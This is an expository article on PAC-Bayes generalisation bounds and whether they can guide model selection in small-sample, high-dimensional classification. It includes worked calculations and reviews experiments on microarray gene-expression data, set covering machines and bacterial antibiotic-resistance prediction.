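# PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds as a Guide to Model Selection in Small-Sample, High-Dimensional Classification

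## The selection problem and the PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a classifier will err on new data. It combines the classifier's errors on its training data with a penalty for complexity, so it requires no separate test data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees that hold with high probability over the draw of the sample, and "Bayes" refers to the prior distribution, which the method takes from Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a first analysis of this kind in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first bounds of the modern type shortly afterwards. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) reports that hundreds of papers have followed, with a burst of interest after 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first such bounds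 for deep neural networks that were low enough to be informative.

Because the bound needs no held-out data, researchers have also proposed using it to choose among classifiers when there are few examples and many measurements. They disagree about whether it works well for this purpose.

### Sixty tissues and five thousand genes

Suppose researchers have measured the activity of 5,000 genes in each of 60 tissue samples, 40 of them tumours and 20 healthy. Gene-expression studies of cancer often have roughly these proportions. The researchers want to choose a rule that will correctly label new samples as tumour or healthy. The candidates are a threshold on a single gene, rules that combine ten or two hundred genes, and linear classifiers on all 5,000 with a stronger or weaker penalty on large weights.

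Choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the 60 samples fails when there are more genes than samples. A linear classifier gives each gene a weight and predicts from the sign of the weighted sum. With 5,000 weights and only 60 samples, the classifier can fit any labelling of the samples, even a random one, barring exact coincidences in the measurements. So a candidate with enough genes and a weak enough penalty makes zero errors on them whether or not the genes have anything to do with cancer.

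Small rules also run into trouble when there are many to choose from. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the situation to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers try, one will hit the bull's eye by luck and be picked. Among 5,000 rules that each guess by coin toss, on average about one will err on 16 or fewer of the 60 tissues, an apparent error rate of at most 27% when the real rate is 50%. Seldin adds that the number of candidates overstates the danger when many are near copies of each other, because copies get lucky together. Rules based on genes that rise and fall together would be an example.

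The usual remedy is to keep some samples out of training and count errors on those. Setting aside 20 of the 60 leaves only 40 for training each candidate, and Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that for some pairs of algorithm and problem, losing the held-out examples raises the error rate from 0 to 0.5. The resulting estimate is also coarse. An error rate on 20 tissues moves in steps of 0.05, and for a classifier with a true error rate of 20%, it falls between 0.10 and 0.30 in about 84% of draws. This makes it hard to distinguish two candidates whose true error rates differ by 0.05, and if there are many candidates, the best score on the held-out set may again be due to luck. Cross-validation, which trains repeatedly on part of the data and tests on the rest, uses every sample in turn, but its estimates also have errors.

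A bound that uses all 60 samples both to train and to judge would avoid the split. Stating one takes a few definitions.

### Risk, prior and posterior

The m examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and each has n features (here m = 60 and n = 5,000). The risk R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution. Its empirical risk r(h) is the fraction of the m training examples that it misclassifies. Langford describes independence as the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, but it is still worth checking for violations, such as two tissues from one patient.

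The prior P and the posterior Q are both distributions over classifiers. P must be fixed without using the examples on which the bound is computed, while Q is chosen after seeing the data. PAC-Bayes theory allows any Q, not only the one that Bayes' rule would derive from P, and Langford keeps the word "prior" in quotation marks to stress that it need not express anybody's beliefs. The bound still holds if the prior puts most of its weight on bad classifiers, but it will be high. McAllester's original aim in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) was to find algorithms that could exploit an informative prior and still carry guarantees for every distribution from which independent examples might come.

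Most PAC-Bayes bounds concern the Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh rule at random from Q for each prediction. Its risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over Q, and its empirical risk r(Q) is the average of r(h). For a task such as diagnosing a tumour, most people would prefer the majority vote, the deterministic classifier that predicts the label with the most weight under Q. If the majority vote errs on an example, at least half the weight of Q errs on it too, so the majority vote can err at most twice as often as the Gibbs classifier. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) derives this factor of two from Markov's inequality and credits it to John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor's work of 2002.

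The factor is safe but often far too large. If three equally weighted rules are each wrong on a different third of the examples, the Gibbs risk is 1/3, but the majority vote never errs because two of the three rules are right on every example. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) makes the general point that voters can compensate for each other's errors, especially when each is weak, and that an analysis of the Gibbs risk alone cannot detect this.

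The last ingredient is a measure of how far Q has moved from P. The KL divergence KL(Q||P) is the average, over classifiers drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero when Q equals P and infinite when Q puts weight on classifiers to which P gives none. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Some examples help to give a feeling for the scale:

- If P spreads its weight evenly over M classifiers and Q picks a single one, the divergence is ln M. Picking one gene out of 5,000 therefore costs 8.5 nats.
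- If Q spreads itself evenly over 10,000 classifiers out of a million, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, against 13.8 for settling on one of them.
- If P is a bell curve of unit width around zero in every direction of weight space, and Q is the same bell curve moved a distance μ, the divergence is μ²/2, whatever the number of features. Five nats buy a move of about 3.2.

The independence from n in the last example is a large part of why people considered using these bounds on data with thousands of features.

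### From single rules to distributions

The simplest bound of the family covers a countable list of classifiers. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, every h on the list satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Here δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The proof assigns each classifier h a share δP(h) and adds up the shares. Alquier calculates a bound of 0.322 at 95% confidence for 100 equally weighted classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best empirical risk of 0.26. With 60 examples the same formula gives 0.51, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from tossing a coin.

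This list version says nothing useful about classifiers with real-valued weights, since a continuous prior gives each single one of them probability zero. The main result of McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, removes that limit by replacing ln(1/P(h)) with KL(Q||P). With probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m−1) ).

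Even for a finite list, this can be the better guarantee because, as in the second example above, when many classifiers fit about equally well, drawing one at random stays much closer to the prior than choosing a single one. McAllester also derived the posterior that minimises the right-hand side. For a finite list, it is a Gibbs distribution, in which the weight of h is proportional to P(h)·exp(−β·r(h)), where β depends on the data. Each extra training error therefore multiplies a classifier's weight by the same factor below one. The paper left open whether one could prove a better guarantee for the majority vote than for the random draw, as intuition suggests.

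### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

The form now in standard use is tighter. It measures the gap between empirical and true risk by the binary relative entropy, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the first version, and Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, sharpened it. For m ≥ 8, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

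kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The proof is short and has three steps.

The first is a change of measure. For any function f of the classifier, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q||P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Take f(h) = m·kl(r(h)||R(h)), which is large for a classifier whose training error is misleading. Because kl is convex, averaging first and comparing afterwards can only shrink it, so

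m·kl(r(Q)||R(Q)) ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln( average over P of e^(m·kl(r(h)||R(h))) ).

The last term no longer contains the posterior Q. It is a single random quantity that depends only on the sample and on P, which is why the bound holds for all Q at once.

The second step uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the average over P is at most its expectation over samples divided by δ, which can replace it in the bound.

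The third step bounds that expectation. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the number of training errors behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin with bias R(h), and Maurer shows that the expectation of e^(m·kl(r(h)||R(h))) is then at most 2√m. When each prediction is counted as either right or wrong, this expectation does not depend on R(h), unless the classifier is always right or always wrong. The bound still holds after averaging over P, provided that P does not depend on the sample. If it did, the errors of the classifiers to which P gives the most weight would no longer behave like tosses of a coin with bias R(h). Combining the three steps and dividing by m gives the theorem.

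Older papers, including Langford's tutorial, have ln((m+1)/δ) where the bound above has ln(2√m/δ), which is 1.4 nats smaller at m = 60. This proof can reduce the term little further, since Maurer also shows that the expectation in the third step is at least √m. The loosest step in the proof is Markov's inequality.

### An inversion by hand

The theorem bounds kl(r(Q)||R(Q)). The resulting upper bound on R(Q) is the largest p for which kl(r(Q)||p) does not exceed the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality.

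Suppose the researchers' posterior has an empirical risk of 0.10, so that the Gibbs classifier gets 6 of the 60 tissues wrong on average, and a KL divergence of 5 nats. With δ = 0.05, 2√60/0.05 is about 310 and its logarithm is 5.74, so the right-hand side is (5 + 5.74)/60, or 0.179. The relative entropy kl(0.10||p) is 0.116 at p = 0.30 and 0.226 at p = 0.40, and it matches the right-hand side at p = 0.36. With 95% confidence, the risk of the Gibbs classifier is therefore at most 0.36.

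With the older logarithmic term the bound would have been 0.38, and with the square-root formula of 2003 it would have been 0.44. The advantage of the kl form grows as the training error falls. If the same posterior made no training errors, the kl form would give 0.16 and the square-root formula 0.34. Alquier notes that with no training errors the kl bound shrinks like 1/m, and the square-root bound only like 1/√m. This difference matters for gene data because perfect fits are common there.

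The classifier got 90% of its training data right, but its bound of 0.36 is uninformative because always guessing "tumour", the more common class, would be wrong on only a third of tissues, if the sample's class proportions match the population's. For the majority vote, the factor of two raises the bound to 0.72. More than half of the numerator is the term ln(2√m/δ), which is the same for every classifier, so the classifier's complexity is not the main reason the bound is high. Even a posterior identical to the prior would get a bound of 0.28 at this empirical risk.

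If the researchers had 600 tissues and everything else stayed the same, the logarithmic term would grow only to 6.89, the right-hand side would drop to 0.0198, and the bound would be 0.17. The gap between the empirical risk and the bound would shrink from 0.26 to 0.07. In practice the gain would be somewhat smaller, because a posterior fitted to 600 samples will usually be further from the prior than one fitted to 60. Maurer considers it normal in machine learning for the divergence to grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size.

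### What selection costs

Training error becomes an unreliable guide when it is used to pick the best of many candidates. Whether picking the lowest of many bounds causes the same problem depends on the priors.

If all the candidates share one prior, the bound needs no correction for the number compared, because the theorem covers every Q simultaneously, including whichever one the researchers choose. They can fix a prior over linear classifiers, train at fifty or fifty thousand different penalty strengths, compute a bound for each and keep the lowest. That bound still holds with probability 1−δ.

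Selecting a model needs no further correction only because the KL term already accounts for the choice. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a paper on training models from human feedback, gives the simplest case. With M fixed candidates and a uniform prior over them, selecting one on the evaluation data makes the KL term exactly ln M.

Candidates with different priors are another matter. Perhaps the researchers want to try ten widths for the bell curve around zero, because they have no idea in advance how large the weights should be. Each width is a separate prior and so a separate theorem, with its own chance δ of failing. To keep the total at δ they must run each of the K theorems at δ/K, which adds ln K to the numerator. This is the union bound. In the worked example it has the following effect on the limit of 0.36 (at 60 samples) or 0.17 (at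 600):

| Samples | One prior | 10 priors | 100 priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The shares need not be equal. Alquier shows that prior number j can have a weight p(j), with the weights summing to one. Its penalty is then ln(1/p(j)), so a width thought likely gets a smaller penalty than an unlikely one. A coarser grid also reduces the penalty. If a tuning constant may lie anywhere from 1 to m, a grid of all the whole numbers adds a penalty of ln m, which is 4.1 nats for 60 samples. A grid in powers of e has only five points in that range and adds 1.6 nats. John Langford and Rich Caruana used such a grid in 2002.

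Reporting the lowest of 100 bounds, each at 95% confidence, without the correction does not give a 95% guarantee. Skipping the correction has much less effect on which candidate is chosen, because adding the same ln K to every candidate's numerator raises all the bounds and can change their order only when two are nearly equal.

### Certifying and ranking

A bound can be used to certify a risk level or to rank candidate classifiers. A certificate might state, with 95% confidence, that a classifier errs on fewer than 20% of new tissues, for example. This requires a low bound, so anything that loosens the bound makes it less useful. Ranking requires only that the bounds put the candidates in the right order. Suppose two classifiers have true risks of 0.15 and 0.20. Bounds of 0.45 and 0.50 would be almost worthless as certificates but would rank the better classifier first, while bounds of 0.22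 and 0.21 would be excellent certificates but would select the worse classifier.

There is little dispute about certification, at least for neural networks. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds on their true risk as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. Ranking is much less settled. A good certificate does not guarantee a good ranking, because the theorem limits each candidate's risk from above but does not determine how far below that limit the risk lies. In the tutorial, Langford warns that choosing the classifier with the lower bound gives a better worst case but "does not imply an improved true error", and adds that another criterion, such as training error, sometimes works better.

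Ranking by the bound relies on a particular rate of exchange between training errors and complexity. At m = 60, a posterior with 6 training errors and a divergence of 5 nats has a bound of 0.36, and so does one with 3 training errors and a divergence of 10.9 nats. Around this point, one training error raises the bound about as much as two nats of divergence. This rate comes from a worst-case analysis, and the theorem does not guarantee that it matches the rate at which real classifiers on real tissues get worse as they move away from the prior. Whether it matches closely enough has to be tested by experiment. Langford found the bound for support vector machines looser than a test-set bound on eight data sets, but still thought it might have "the right 'shape'" for setting their penalty.

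## Sparsity and margin as the price of complexity: the gene-expression case

Ranking classifiers by their bounds can work only if the complexity term tracks something that makes classifiers fail on new tissues. With gene-expression data, one natural candidate is the number of genes a classifier uses, because a learner that may combine ten genes has far more rules to choose from than one limited to a single gene. Another is the margin, because a threshold that works only at one precise value is more likely to work by chance than one that works anywhere in a wide interval.

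Marchand and Shah (2004) derived a bound that combines sparsity and margin, and an algorithm based on it, in *PAC-Bayes Learning of Conjunctions and Classification of Gene-Expression Data*. Shah, Marchand and Corbeil (2010) extended the work to six data sets and compared it with two other bounds in *Feature Selection with Conjunctions of Decision Stumps and Learning from Microarray Data*. Biologists also want few genes because a test for two or three is cheaper to build and easier to check in the laboratory than a test for thousands.

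### The cost of a gene

A decision stump compares a single gene's expression with a threshold and outputs 1 if the expression lies on the chosen side, and 0 otherwise. A conjunction of decision stumps predicts the positive class only if all of its stumps output 1. For example, "tumour if gene 12 is above 300 and gene 950 is below 80" is a conjunction of two stumps. Swapping the classes gives a disjunction, which uses "or" in place of "and".

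Marchand and Shah's prior P draws a conjunction at random. It first draws the number of genes k with probability p(k), then a set of k genes uniformly from all sets of that size, then a direction for each gene by coin toss, and finally a threshold for each gene uniformly between A and B, the lowest and highest values the gene can take. A and B must come from knowledge of the measurement, since a prior may not depend on the sample.

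After seeing the data, the learner fixes the genes and the directions, and chooses an interval from a to b for each gene. Under the posterior Q, the gene's threshold is uniformly distributed over that interval. The interval can be wide if the two classes have well-separated expression levels, because many thresholds then classify the data equally well.

On each conjunction that it can draw, Q has a density equal to the product of 1/(b−a) over the genes used. The density of P is p(k)/(C(n,k)·2^k) times the product of 1/(B−A), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k genes from n. The ratio of the two densities is the same for every conjunction that Q can draw, so the KL divergence needs no averaging and is simply the logarithm of that ratio:

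KL(Q||P) = ln C(n,k) + k ln 2 + ln(1/p(k)) + Σ ln((B−A)/(b−a)),

with the sum running over the k genes used. The first three terms depend only on the number of genes. The last one depends on the margins. It is zero for an interval that spans a gene's whole range and grows as the interval narrows.

Shah and colleagues set p(k) to (6/π²)/(k+1)², which favours small numbers of genes but falls off slowly. One of their data sets has 62 colon tissues, 40 of them tumours, and 2,000 genes. In a sample run the algorithm used one gene, with an interval that covered 0.42 of the gene's range. The cost of that classifier in nats is as follows:

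| Part of the classifier | Term | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Which gene | ln 2000 | 7.6 |
| Direction | ln 2 | 0.7 |
| Number of genes | ln(1/p(1)) | 1.9 |
| Threshold interval | ln(1/0.42) | 0.9 |
| Total | | 11.0 |

Naming the gene accounts for most of the total, but this part grows only with the logarithm of n. Ten times as many genes would add 2.3 nats. The 2,000 genes were selected from 6,500 by their intensity in the same 62 tissues, and counting all 6,500 would add 1.2 nats. This slow growth is the main argument for using such a bound when there are thousands of features.

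### When a second gene lowers the bound

There are about two million pairs among 2,000 genes, so naming a pair takes 14.5 nats. With the extra direction and the change in p(k) included, using two genes instead of one adds 8.4 nats, plus the second gene's own margin term. Narrowing the first gene's interval to 1/4,500 of its width would add the same 8.4 nats. The bound therefore trades margin against sparsity, but with 2,000 genes to choose from, the number of genes used matters much more.

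Five-fold cross-validation on the 62 tissues leaves about 50 for training. With 50 training tissues, the 8.4 nats add 0.17 to the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, an increase that the second gene must offset. If the second gene's interval also covers 0.42 of its range, the increase is 0.19.

Suppose the one-gene classifier gets 6 of the 50 training tissues wrong, an empirical risk of 0.12. With δ = 0.05 and the older logarithmic term that Shah and colleagues use, ln((m+1)/δ), its bound is 0.52. A two-gene classifier has the same bound when its empirical risk is 0.047, or slightly more than two errors, so the second gene must remove nearly four of the six errors to keep the bound from rising. If the first gene makes only one or two errors, no second gene can lower the bound, even one that removes every error and has the widest possible interval.

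With 500 tissues and the same empirical risk of 0.12, a classifier using only the first gene makes 60 errors, and adding the second gene would have to remove only about ten of them. The preference for a single gene is therefore partly an effect of the sample size and need not reflect the biology.

The complexity penalty may also be too high. It treats all two million gene pairs as separate chances to fit the data by luck, but in real tissues many genes rise and fall together. This is Seldin's point about near copies, and it suggests that a learner that strictly follows the bound will select too few genes.

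### Thresholds in bits and thresholds from examples

Shah and colleagues derived two other bounds for the same conjunctions. These bounds differ from the PAC-Bayes bound mainly in how they account for the thresholds.

Their Occam's razor bound is related to the simple bound for a countable list of classifiers, but is tighter. It needs a countable set of thresholds, so the learner picks each one from a grid. A code of l bits selects one of 2^l evenly spaced values in the gene's range. The learner uses the shortest code that gives a value inside the interval of equally good thresholds, so wider intervals need fewer bits. For the colon gene, one bit is always enough. Encoding the threshold and the code's length together adds at most 2.6 nats, compared with 0.9 in the PAC-Bayes bound. However, the resulting classifier is deterministic, and the bound can use the exact binomial distribution of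 its errors.

Sample compression sets a stump's threshold to the expression level of its gene in one training tissue, so that tissue, the gene and the direction are enough to rebuild the stump. The rest of the training set can then serve as a test set, with a penalty for the number of ways in which the learner could have chosen the tissues. Naming one tissue among 50 adds 3.9 nats to that penalty, however wide the margin is. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) uses this stump as its introductory example and extends such bounds to random forests and neural networks. For the networks it uses Pick-To-Learn, which trains on a small subset of the data and keeps adding the worst-predicted example until the model gets all the others right. The fewer examples it adds, the lower the bound.

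### The greedy search

Finding the conjunction with the lowest bound is at least as hard as the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so Shah and colleagues build the conjunction one stump at a time. Since a single stump that outputs 0 is enough to make the whole conjunction predict the negative class, a good stump rules out many negative examples and few positive ones. At each step the algorithm adds the stump with the highest value of

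(share of the remaining negatives ruled out) − c·(share of the positives ruled out) − η·ln((B−A)/(b−a)).

An example whose expression level falls inside the interval counts partially, because a random threshold would rule it out only some of the time. The search ends when no negative examples remain or the conjunction reaches its maximum number of genes.

David Haussler proved in 1988 that if some conjunction of r features fits all m training examples, greedy covering finds one with at most r ln m features, regardless of how many irrelevant features there are. Marchand and Shah cite this result as their motivation for using conjunctions on gene data.

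The last term of the formula comes from the KL divergence, but its weight η does not. The theorem implies a definite trade-off between errors, number of genes and margins, whereas Shah and colleagues choose c, η and the maximum number of genes by cross-validation.

### Six microarray data sets

The test used six data sets with 34 to 72 tissues each. One was the colon data, and two were on medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour: B_MD (classic against desmoplastic tumours) and C_MD (survivors against patients whose treatment failed). In the other three, the classes were two types of leukaemia, two types of lung cancer, and breast tumours with and without oestrogen receptors. The lung data had 918 genes, and the medulloblastoma, leukaemia and breast data had 7,129.

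Shah and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation on 20 random orderings of each data set. They chose the parameters and gene subsets by nested five-fold cross-validation within each training set. This avoids the biased gene selection that had made earlier results look better than they were. They compared their method with AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules in a weighted sum, and with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary that keeps the two classes furthest apart. One version of the SVM used all the genes, and another used only those with the largest differences between the class averages.

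The table gives the average number of errors, with the number of genes in brackets. The PAC-Bayes column is for the majority vote.

| Data set | Tissues | Always guessing the larger class | SVM, all genes | SVM, selected genes | AdaBoost | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 62 | 22 | 12.8 | 14.4 (256) | 15.2 (20) | 14.7 (1.5) |
| B_MD | 34 | 9 | 13.2 | 7.2 (32) | 9.8 (20) | 8.6 (1.2) |
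| C_MD | 60 | 21 | 28.2 | 23.1 (1,024) | 21.2 (50) | 22.9 (3.4) |
| Leukaemia | 72 | 25 | 21.3 | 14.0 (64) | 17.8 (20) | 23.6 (3.2) |
| Lung | 52 | 13 | 8.8 | 6.8 (64) | 2.4 (1) | 4.2 (1.2) |
| Breast | 49 | 24 | 15.3 | 10.3 (256) | 9.8 (50) | 12.4 (2.6) |

The PAC-Bayes method was never the most accurate, but on five of the data sets it made only one to three more errors than the best competitor, and it beat the SVM with all genes on four. It used one to four genes on average. The exception was leukaemia, where the SVM with 64 selected genes made about ten fewer errors and the PAC-Bayes classifier was barely better than guessing.

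The genes it selected were biologically plausible. For lung cancer, the final classifier used only cyclin D1, a well-known cancer marker. For the breast tumours, which were labelled by oestrogen-receptor status, the first gene it selected was the one that encodes this receptor.

The other two bounds led to much worse classifiers. The Occam's razor method made more errors than always guessing the same class on all six data sets, and the sample-compression method did so on four. Shah and colleagues suggest that both methods give too much weight to short descriptions and too little to the margin. All three methods apply the same penalty for naming a gene, so their treatment of the thresholds probably explains much of the gap, although their greedy searches also differ.

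These results support using the bound to design an algorithm. They are weaker evidence for using it to choose a model, because the parameters were chosen by cross-validation. Shah and colleagues conclude only that their bounds "can potentially guide" that choice.

### The bounds on the six data sets

Shah and colleagues also computed the bounds for a single run. The next table gives them as numbers of errors, so a bound of 33 on 62 tissues corresponds to a risk of 0.53. It also includes a simpler variant of the algorithm that uses the same width for every interval and puts the threshold in the middle.

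| Data set | Always guessing | Gibbs errors | Bound | Errors, fixed width | Bound, fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 22 | 12 | 33 | 14 | 34 |
| B_MD | 9 | 7 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| C_MD | 21 | 21 | 45 | 28 | 48 |
| Leukaemia | 25 | 22 | 48 | 21 | 46 |
| Lung | 13 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 29 |
| Breast | 24 | 11 | 29 | 11 | 31 |

All six bounds are uninformative because each is higher than the error of always guessing the larger class. Five are also higher than the error of tossing a coin. On C_MD the classifier itself is no better than the constant guess. The Gibbs classifier matched it in this run, and even the majority vote averaged 22.9 errors over the 20 orderings, compared with 21 for the constant guess.

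The complexity term accounts for nearly all of this. On C_MD the run used five genes, with intervals that covered 8% of the range on average. With 48 training tissues and δ = 0.05, such a classifier would have a bound of 0.75 even if it made no training errors, which matches the 45 of 60 in the table. On the lung data and B_MD, no conjunction that uses a gene could have had an informative bound. On the lung data, with 42 training tissues, even a one-gene conjunction with no training errors and the widest possible interval has a bound of 0.32, while always guessing the majority class is wrong on a quarter of the tissues.

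Marchand and Shah reported smaller error bounds in 2004 for three of the data sets, including 18 of 62 for colon. The colon bound would have been informative, but it is hard to reconcile with the later formula, which gives about 19 of 62 for the same gene and interval even with no training errors. The classifier made 12 errors on held-out tissues, so it probably made some training errors too, and the 2010 bound of 33 looks more reliable.

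Shah and colleagues reply that the problem is the shortage of data, not the bound. They calculate that if the data sets had 500 examples and the classifiers kept the same accuracy and number of genes, the bounds would be about 12% for lung and 30% for colon. Both would be informative, because always predicting the more common class gives error rates of 25% and 35%. This is a fair defence of the bound as a certificate for larger studies, but it offers little to researchers who have 60 tissue samples and cannot get more.

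An uninformative bound could still rank models correctly. Shah and colleagues did not check this, but their table allows a small test. On colon, C_MD and lung, the variable-width classifier made fewer errors than the fixed-width one and had the lower bound. On leukaemia it made one more error and had the higher bound. The two made equally many errors on the other two data sets. So the bound was never lower for the less accurate variant. This evidence is weak because each data set had a single run and several differences were only one or two errors, but the paper has no other evidence on whether the bound ranks classifiers correctly.

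### Choosing set covering machines by their bound

Researchers have tested bound-based selection more directly on the set covering machine, the algorithm from which Marchand and Shah adapted their greedy search. *The Set Covering Machine* (Marchand and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) introduced the algorithm, which builds a conjunction or disjunction from any collection of yes-or-no features. The features are often balls, each with one training example at its centre and another on its border. A ball assigns the centre's label to everything inside it and the opposite label to everything outside. A few training examples are enough to rebuild the classifier, so a sample-compression bound applies.

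The machine has two settings, the penalty for ruling out a positive example and the point at which to stop adding features. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor proposed setting them either by cross-validation or by picking the classifier with the lowest bound. *A Pseudo-Boolean Set Covering Machine*, by Germain, Giguère and colleagues, reports that the bound was as good as cross-validation in the 2002 experiments, and calls this exceptional for a risk bound. *The Set Covering Machine with Data-Dependent Half-Spaces*, which replaces the balls with half-spaces, also reports that its bound is an effective guide for model selection.

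The 2002 bound is wrong. In *Revised Loss Bounds for the Set Covering Machine and Sample-Compression Loss Bounds*, Hussain, Laviolette and colleagues (2007) found an error in a step of the proof that treats positive and negative examples separately. As a result, the formula could give a low value to a classifier that misclassified almost every positive example but few negatives. It may still have ranked the classifiers in the experiments well, because a greedy search rarely produces such classifiers. If so, its success in model selection did not depend on its being a valid bound.

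Similarly, Germain and colleagues report that, in their experience, a much simpler score selects equally good models. The score is the number of examples needed to describe the classifier plus the number of training errors. It simplifies another bound, published by Marchand and Sokolova in 2005, which penalises naming an example that the classifier uses about as much as naming one that it gets wrong. In the colon example, by contrast, the penalty for a second gene equalled that for nearly four errors. The penalties differ because a ball uses the distance between whole examples, so the classifier doesn't need to pick one feature out of thousands. Good results for set covering machines with balls are therefore weak evidence about how large the penalty for a gene should be.

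The main experiment by Germain and colleagues also tests, unintentionally, whether the simple score ranks classifiers correctly by risk. To see how close the greedy search comes to the lowest possible score, they ran exact solvers on seven standard benchmark data sets, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 training examples. In 17 of the 28 cases, the solver SCIP found a classifier with a lower score than the greedy one. That classifier had a higher test error in ten cases, a lower test error in six and the same test error in one. For bupa (liver disorders) with 50 examples, the score fell from 14 to 12 and the test error rose from 43% to 50%. Germain and colleagues conclude that the greedy search is remarkably good. The results may also mean that once a classifier's score is near the minimum, small further reductions carry no information about its risk. Each case used only one random split, so the count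 of ten to six does not show that lower scores increase test error.

Adding the margin to the bound gave mixed results. Laviolette, Marchand and Shah, in *A PAC-Bayes approach to the Set Covering Machine*, let the radius of each ball vary within an interval, as the thresholds do in the gene classifiers. On seven data sets with 107 to 353 training examples, the new version made fewer test errors than the old one on five. The only significant difference was on a set of US congressional voting records, where errors fell from 27 to 12 while the number of balls rose from 10 to 18. Here too, the researchers chose the parameters by cross-validation.

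*Using Generalization Error Bounds to Train the Set Covering Machine* (2008) minimises generalisation error bounds directly, which leaves no parameters to tune. Laviolette, Marchand and colleagues (2010) derived bounds that control both sparsity and margin in *Learning the Set Covering Machine by Bound Minimization and Margin-Sparsity Trade-Off*. They report that these bounds can guide model selection well enough for the machine to learn by minimising them.

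### Antibiotic resistance and millions of features

*Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees* (Drouin, Letarte and colleagues, 2019) provides the best test in this line of work on data with far more features than examples. Its classifiers predict from a bacterium's genome whether an antibiotic will work against it. Each feature records whether a particular sequence of 31 DNA letters, called a k-mer, occurs in the genome. The 12 benchmark data sets have 120 to 5,022 genomes and 5 to 70 million k-mers.

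Drouin and colleagues trained set covering machines and classification trees, and chose the settings of each in two ways: by the lowest sample-compression bound and by ten-fold cross-validation. They trained on 80% of the genomes, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this ten times. Over the 24 comparisons (12 data sets and two algorithms), selection by the bound gave the higher average accuracy in eight, cross-validation in seven, and they were equal in nine. No difference was larger than 1.3 percentage points. The table shows the accuracy on five of the data sets, with the average number of k-mers in brackets:

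| Species | Genomes | Set covering, bound | Set covering, cross-validation | Tree, bound | Tree, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K. pneumoniae* | 2,107 | 95.0% (3.9) | 95.3% (7.9) | 94.9% (4.3) | 94.8% (8.8) |
| *E. coli* | 1,524 | 81.8% (4.6) | 83.0% (6.2) | 80.8% (7.0) | 81.2% (13.3) |
| *A. baumannii* | 499 | 84.9% (2.7) | 85.7% (10.6) | 86.4% (3.4) | 86.3% (9.6) |
| *S. enterica* | 347 | 91.3% (1.0) | 90.7% (1.6) | 91.3% (1.0) | 90.0% (3.6) |
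| *S. haemolyticus* | 120 | 92.5% (1.0) | 93.3% (1.0) | 92.5% (1.0) | 93.3% (1.0) |

Models selected with the bound matched those selected by cross-validation while using fewer k-mers, often less than half as many. Selection with the bound also took one round of training per setting, compared with ten for cross-validation, and could use all the training data. This is good evidence that a bound can be used to choose a model when features outnumber examples by thousands to one.

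The result depends partly on how the bound for the set covering machine encodes each k-mer. It uses the k-mer's position in one of a few training genomes, which takes ln(2N) nats per rule, where N is the total number of letters in those genomes. For a single bacterial genome of a few million letters, this is about 16 nats, regardless of k-mer length. Picking one of the 4^31 possible sequences of 31 letters would instead take 43 nats.

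Sixteen nats matter more when there are fewer genomes. A further rule adds about 0.013 to the exponent of the bound with the roughly 1,200 training genomes for *E. coli*, but 0.17 with the 96 for *S. haemolyticus*, as much as the second gene did on the colon data. Comparing the two selection methods at that size reveals little, since both chose a single k-mer on the two smallest data sets. On one of these, *E. faecium*, that k-mer classified every test genome correctly. Most of the evidence that the bound can choose between simpler and more complex classifiers comes from data sets with several hundred genomes or more.

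A preference for few rules also suits resistance, because a single gene or mutation can often cause it. Differences between tissues may be spread over many genes, as the leukaemia results suggest. Even among the bacteria, the sparsest model was not always the best. On *A. baumannii*, SVMs that used all the k-mers were 88.6% accurate, which is higher than every model for that species in the table. Drouin and colleagues used their bounds only to choose within the two rule-based families, not to compare those families with SVMs.

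Bacteria in a database are often close relatives, so their genomes are not independent examples, which weakens the bound's guarantee. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of the field, warns that rule-based methods tend to treat this population structure as a cause of resistance. A random split also puts relatives in both the training and held-out data, which can inflate accuracy in cross-validation and in the final test. Some of the agreement between the two selection methods could come from this shared flaw.

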